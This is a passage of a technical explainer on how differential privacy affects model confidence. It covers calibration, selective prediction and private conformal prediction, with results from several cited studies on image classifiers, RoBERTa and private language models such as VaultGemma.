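θ_new = θ − η · [ (1/B) · Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ]

where the noise has a standard deviation of σC/B. With C = 1, a gradient of length 0.5 passes unchanged and one of length 20 shrinks to 1. In a batch of 100, no record can then move the average by more than 0.01. With σ = 1, the noise in each parameter is typically about that large too, so it helps to hide whether the record was there. Without clipping, an extreme record could move the average by any amount, and no fixed level of noise would hide it.

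Each training step weakens the privacy guarantee, so ε grows during training. The developer chooses σ so that ε reaches its intended value at the end.

### Surer of the wrong answer

Clipping and noise most weaken what a model learns from unusual records. In *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023) use synthetic data to show how this can affect confidence. They scattered 1,000 points of one class around the centre of a plane and placed a single point of a second class about 10 units away. They trained logistic regression, which separates the classes with a straight line and is more confident about points further from the line.

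Without differential privacy, the model classified the outlier correctly. At ε = 7, 3 and 1, it misclassified the outlier, and its confidence in the wrong class rose as ε decreased. An operator who reviews only low-confidence predictions could therefore miss this error.

At small ε, the definition of differential privacy nearly guarantees that training on an outlier won't correct a model that would otherwise be confidently wrong about it. Suppose 99% of training runs without the outlier produce a model that misclassifies it with confidence above 0.9. Adding the outlier to the training data can raise the share of runs that don't from 1% to at most e^ε · 1%, which is 2.7% at ε = 1 and 20% at ε = 3. At ε = 1, at least 97% of models trained on the outlier would therefore still misclassify it with confidence above 0.9.

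DP requires the model to treat the outlier almost as if it had not been in the training data. This doesn't require the model to be confident, because a model that detected unfamiliar inputs could still abstain. But many classifiers are confident about unfamiliar inputs, like the one that labeled a teapot as a cat, dog or fox.

A patient with a rare disease is an outlier in the training data. The last section suggested that such patients are the easiest to identify from a model's confidence, so they gain the most from differential privacy (DP), but a model trained with DP also learns the least from them. It could learn more if the data included other patients with the same disease, because k similar records can together change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of up to roughly e^(kε), which grows quickly with k.

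### Which estimates are free

Under DP, an operator can compute confidence estimates from the private model without increasing ε, as long as the calculations don't go back to the training data. Estimates that need another training run on the same data increase the total ε, so they must fit within the privacy budget.

Taking the highest class probability uses no extra privacy budget, and neither does Monte Carlo dropout, but an ensemble does. To keep a total of ε, Rabanser and colleagues had to train each of five members at roughly ε/√5, which is about 3.1 for a total of 7 and 0.45 for a total of 1. (Adding up the members' budgets would allow only ε/5 each, but a closer analysis of their combined privacy loss allows more.) Each member is therefore noisier than a single model trained with the whole budget. SelectiveNet has the same problem because it trains a separate model for each target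 coverage.

Comparing versions of the model saved during training works somewhat like an ensemble. It causes no additional privacy loss, because the guarantee of DP-SGD already covers every intermediate version. The method checks whether each saved version gave the same label as the final one. Each disagreement adds to a score, with disagreements from later in training adding more, and the system abstains if the score is too high.

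Rabanser and colleagues tested these methods on four sets of small images. They measured how many cases a private model could answer while matching the accuracy of a non-private model that answered everything.

| Images | Saved versions, ε = 7 | Saved versions, ε = 3 | Saved versions, ε = 1 | Highest probability, ε = 1 | Ensemble of five, ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
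| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Comparing saved versions of the model was the best method, or tied for best, in every case but one. The exception was CIFAR-10 at ε = 7, where using the model's highest probability did better, with a coverage of 0.29, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

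At ε = 1, an operator of the CIFAR-10 model would have to send 96 of every 100 photographs to a person. This result probably depends a good deal on how the researchers trained the model. When other researchers started from a network pretrained on other images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only about 3.5 points at ε = 8, from 83% to 79.5%. With a perfect confidence score, that model could match the non-private model's accuracy at a coverage of about 0.96.

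### Lost accuracy or lost self-knowledge?

A private model could need low coverage because it makes more errors, or because its confidence is a less reliable guide to which answers are wrong. Comparing models of equal accuracy would separate these causes, but stopping a private model's training early to match another model's accuracy also lowers its ε. Rabanser and colleagues instead compare each model with the best it could do at its own accuracy.

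Suppose a model gets a share a of all cases right. A perfect confidence score would accept every right answer before any wrong one, so accuracy at coverage c would be

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

A model with a = 0.8 could then answer 80% of cases without an error, and its accuracy would fall to 89% if it answered 90% of them. The accuracy-normalized score is the area between this ideal curve and the model's actual curve, so zero is perfect and a higher score is worse.

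For the method that compares saved versions of a model, the score rose from 0.007 without DP to 0.032 at ε = 1 on FashionMNIST, and from 0.009 to 0.152 on CIFAR-10. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that DP makes a model worse at detecting its own errors, in addition to making it less accurate.

The score still depends partly on accuracy, though. If confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, accuracy has the same value, a, at every coverage, and the area is −a · ln a. That is 0.05 for a model with 95% accuracy and 0.31 for one with 60%, even though confidence is equally useless in both. Some of the rise on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from lower accuracy. AUROC would be a cleaner test, because it doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong. Their conclusion may well be right, and the outlier shows how it could happen, but the score overstates the evidence for it.

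### Repairing the average

In *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that differential privacy (DP) worsened calibration on seven tasks, although one might expect it to help by stopping a model from memorizing its training data. They fine-tuned pretrained models with DP at ε = 8, so the privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. The first three tasks in the table use image collections, and the other four are sentence tasks for RoBERTa, a small language model used here as a classifier.

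| Task | Accuracy without DP | Accuracy with DP | ECE without DP | ECE with DP | ECE after private temperature scaling | ECE after private Platt scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 83% | 80% | 0.079 | 0.090 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| SUN397 | 70% | 68% | 0.106 | 0.130 | 0.076 | 0.104 |
| Food101 | 82% | 76% | 0.035 | 0.154 | 0.054 | 0.055 |
| MNLI | 86% | 83% | 0.070 | 0.166 | 0.085 | 0.049 |
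| QNLI | 91% | 85% | 0.028 | 0.149 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| QQP | 90% | 87% | 0.089 | 0.130 | 0.064 | 0.067 |
| SST-2 | 93% | 89% | 0.043 | 0.105 | 0.067 | 0.020 |

In the examples Zhang and colleagues examined closely, the private models gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 1. Lower accuracy didn't explain the poor calibration. When they stopped training a non-private MNLI model after two passes through the data, its accuracy was 84%, close to the private model's 83%, but its expected calibration error was only 0.029. Overfitting didn't explain it either, because in a test on QNLI the private model was about as badly calibrated on its training data as on new data.

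Clipping was the main cause of the miscalibration. Removing it while keeping the noise sharply reduced ECE and raised accuracy, but a model trained this way has no privacy guarantee.

A small calculation suggests how clipping makes a model overconfident. Suppose that ten cases look identical to a model and its answer is right for nine of them. In ordinary training, each case pulls the confidence towards its own outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, with a force equal to the distance between the two. At a confidence of 0.9, the nine right cases pull up with a force of 0.1 each and the wrong one pulls down with 0.9, so the forces balance and the model is calibrated. If clipping limits every pull to 0.1, the wrong case can pull down with only 0.1. Confidence then rises to about 0.989, where the nine upward pulls also add up to 0.1, though the model is still right only nine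 times in ten.

Zhang and colleagues correct this with private versions of temperature scaling and Platt scaling. They set aside a tenth of the data, train the model on the rest, and then fit the scaling on the held-out tenth, using DP-SGD both times. Each record is used in only one stage, so both stages can use the full ε without raising the total above ε. The main drawback is having fewer records to train on, which lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 points. Noise hardly affects a single number like the temperature. On CIFAR-10, ECE was 0.0221 after private temperature scaling and 0.0222 after the non-private version.

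The paper reports a 3.1-fold average reduction in ECE. That figure seems to pool the two methods, since in the published results temperature scaling reduces ECE about 2.3-fold on average and Platt scaling about 3.9-fold. Either method removes most of the average miscalibration with little computation.

As with other models, recalibration doesn't fix a poor ranking of cases. Suppose a private model that chooses between two labels assigns a confidence of 0.99 to a wrong answer on an outlier and 0.95 to a right answer on an ordinary case. A temperature of 2 lowers these to 0.91 and 0.81, so any threshold that accepts the ordinary case still accepts the outlier. A rare case also has almost no influence on the fitted temperature.

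Private temperature scaling also transfers only partly to new kinds of cases. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose reliance on shortcuts, the private MNLI model was right 52% of the time and had an ECE of 0.48. Private temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 0.35, which still left the model far too confident.

### Private answer sets

Conformal prediction needs its own privacy protection, because its cutoff comes from the calibration records. In the earlier example with 99 held-out images, the cutoff was the 90th smallest score, which belongs to one image. If the images were patients' scans, publishing the cutoff would reveal something about one patient, even if the model was private.

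An earlier method by Angelopoulos and colleagues picks the cutoff at random from a grid, strongly favouring values near the right rank. It also aims somewhat high, which makes the sets larger but keeps their full guaranteed hit rate despite the randomness.

*Differentially Private Conformal Prediction via Quantile Binary Search* (Romanus and Molinari, 2025) finds the cutoff by repeated halving. At each step, the method counts the calibration scores below the middle of the range, adds noise to the count, and uses the noisy count to decide which half to search next. It doesn't aim above the target hit rate, so the actual rate can fall slightly short. The paper measures privacy on a related scale, ρ, where smaller values are again more private. At ρ = 0.1 with 3,000 calibration records, its formula puts the hit rate within about 1.8 percentage points of the target, with 99% probability. (The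 paper's own worked example gives 1.5.) With 300 records, the margin is 18 points, which is too wide to be a useful guarantee.

They compared the two methods on simulated data with two classes, a private model and a target hit rate of 90%.

| Privacy setting | Hit rate, older method | Labels per set, older method | Hit rate, halving | Labels per set, halving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 100% | 2.00 | 90.0% | 1.40 |
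| 1 | 92.2% | 1.48 | 90.0% | 1.40 |
| 10 | 90.2% | 1.41 | 90.0% | 1.40 |

At the strictest setting, the older method returned both labels nearly every time, which gives the user no information. But the comparison is probably unfair to it, because the halving method seems to have had a much looser privacy limit in the first row. Romanus and Molinari treat a ρ of 0.1 as equal to an ε of 0.1, but the conversion formula in their own paper, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)), gives an ε of about 2.2 when δ is 0.00001.

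Private training enlarged the prediction sets more than the private cutoff did. With the halving method at a setting of 1, sets averaged 1.18 labels for a non-private model and 1.40 for a private one. The share of sets with a single label fell from 82% to 60%, so a system that answers only in those cases would defer more than twice as often.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction*, turn privacy to the operator's advantage. Conformal prediction normally holds records back because a model is more confident about those it trained on. A private model can't treat any record very differently for having trained on it, so Wu and colleagues use all the data for both training and calibration. To allow for the difference that remains, they replace the permitted miss rate α with

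α₁ = e^(−ε₁) · (α − δ)

where ε₁ is the privacy budget for training. They then subtract 2/(n · ε₂) for the noise in choosing the cutoff, where ε₂ is the budget for that step and n the number of records. With α = 0.1, 2,000 records and 0.05 for each budget, the method aims for a miss rate of about 0.075 instead of 0.1.

This works only when privacy is strict. At ε₁ = 8, the value used in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, α₁ would be about 1 in 30,000, and sets built for such a low miss rate would rule out almost nothing.

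In tests that predicted numerical quantities at a total ε of 0.1, the new method gave shorter intervals than the older one and came closer to the 90% target. But the older method was again at a disadvantage, because Wu and colleagues split both its data and its privacy budget in half between training and calibration. Since the two halves of the data don't overlap, each stage could have used the full budget, as in Zhang and colleagues' recalibration. The new method's hit-rate guarantee also depends on two extra assumptions about how the random cutoff behaves, which an operator would find hard to check.

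All these methods require contributors to trust the operator with the raw calibration data. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) considers hospitals that don't trust whoever does the calibration. Each contributor adds noise to its labels or scores before sending them, and the cutoff calculation corrects for the noise. This also protects the data from the operator, but noise in every record does more damage than noise in one final number, so it generally takes more data to get equally small sets.

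### Language models

Most of these experiments used small image classifiers, and RoBERTa only chose among two or three labels. There is much less evidence for models that write text. *VaultGemma* (2025) introduces an open model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained with DP from the start, on the same mixture of data as its Gemma 2 models. There appears to be no published measurement of the model's ECE, AUROC or selective risk.

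The closest evidence is about false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles from a title and used another language model to check each claim against the real article. On AI topics, 43% of VaultGemma's claims passed this check, compared with 52% for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size. On science topics, the figures were 40% and 50%. VaultGemma did no better on science than GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019 and predates the articles. Gemma 3 differs from VaultGemma in more than privacy, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap.

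Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on articles written after its original training data ended. On AI topics, 38% of its claims were supported without differential privacy, 34% at ε = 16 and 32% at ε = 8. The drop at ε = 16 was small enough to be chance, but human raters also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

They then looked at the model's token probabilities. One measure was the smallest number of tokens that together hold 90% of the probability for the next token. Another was e raised to the power of the entropy, which is 8 if the model spreads its probability evenly over eight tokens. Both grew as ε fell, so stronger privacy made the model less sure of its next token. Zhang and colleagues saw the reverse in classifiers.

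The two findings don't necessarily conflict. RoBERTa saw many examples of each label, and clipping pushed its confidence too high. GPT-J had to learn particular facts from a few passages, and under DP it may simply not have learned them, so its probabilities stayed spread out. In a separate test with GPT-2 and invented capital cities, the pretrained model learned a fact from one appearance per pass through the data without DP. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts. (With so little data, a given ε takes far more noise than it would in a large training run.)

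A model with flatter probabilities can still be overconfident if its accuracy has fallen more than its confidence. Ramesh and colleagues measured how spread out the probabilities were and how many claims were false, but not whether the less certain claims were the false ones, which is what an operator would need to know. The private models also tended to repeat the same false statements. This is discouraging for methods based on repeated sampling, such as semantic entropy, which can't catch an error that appears in every sample.
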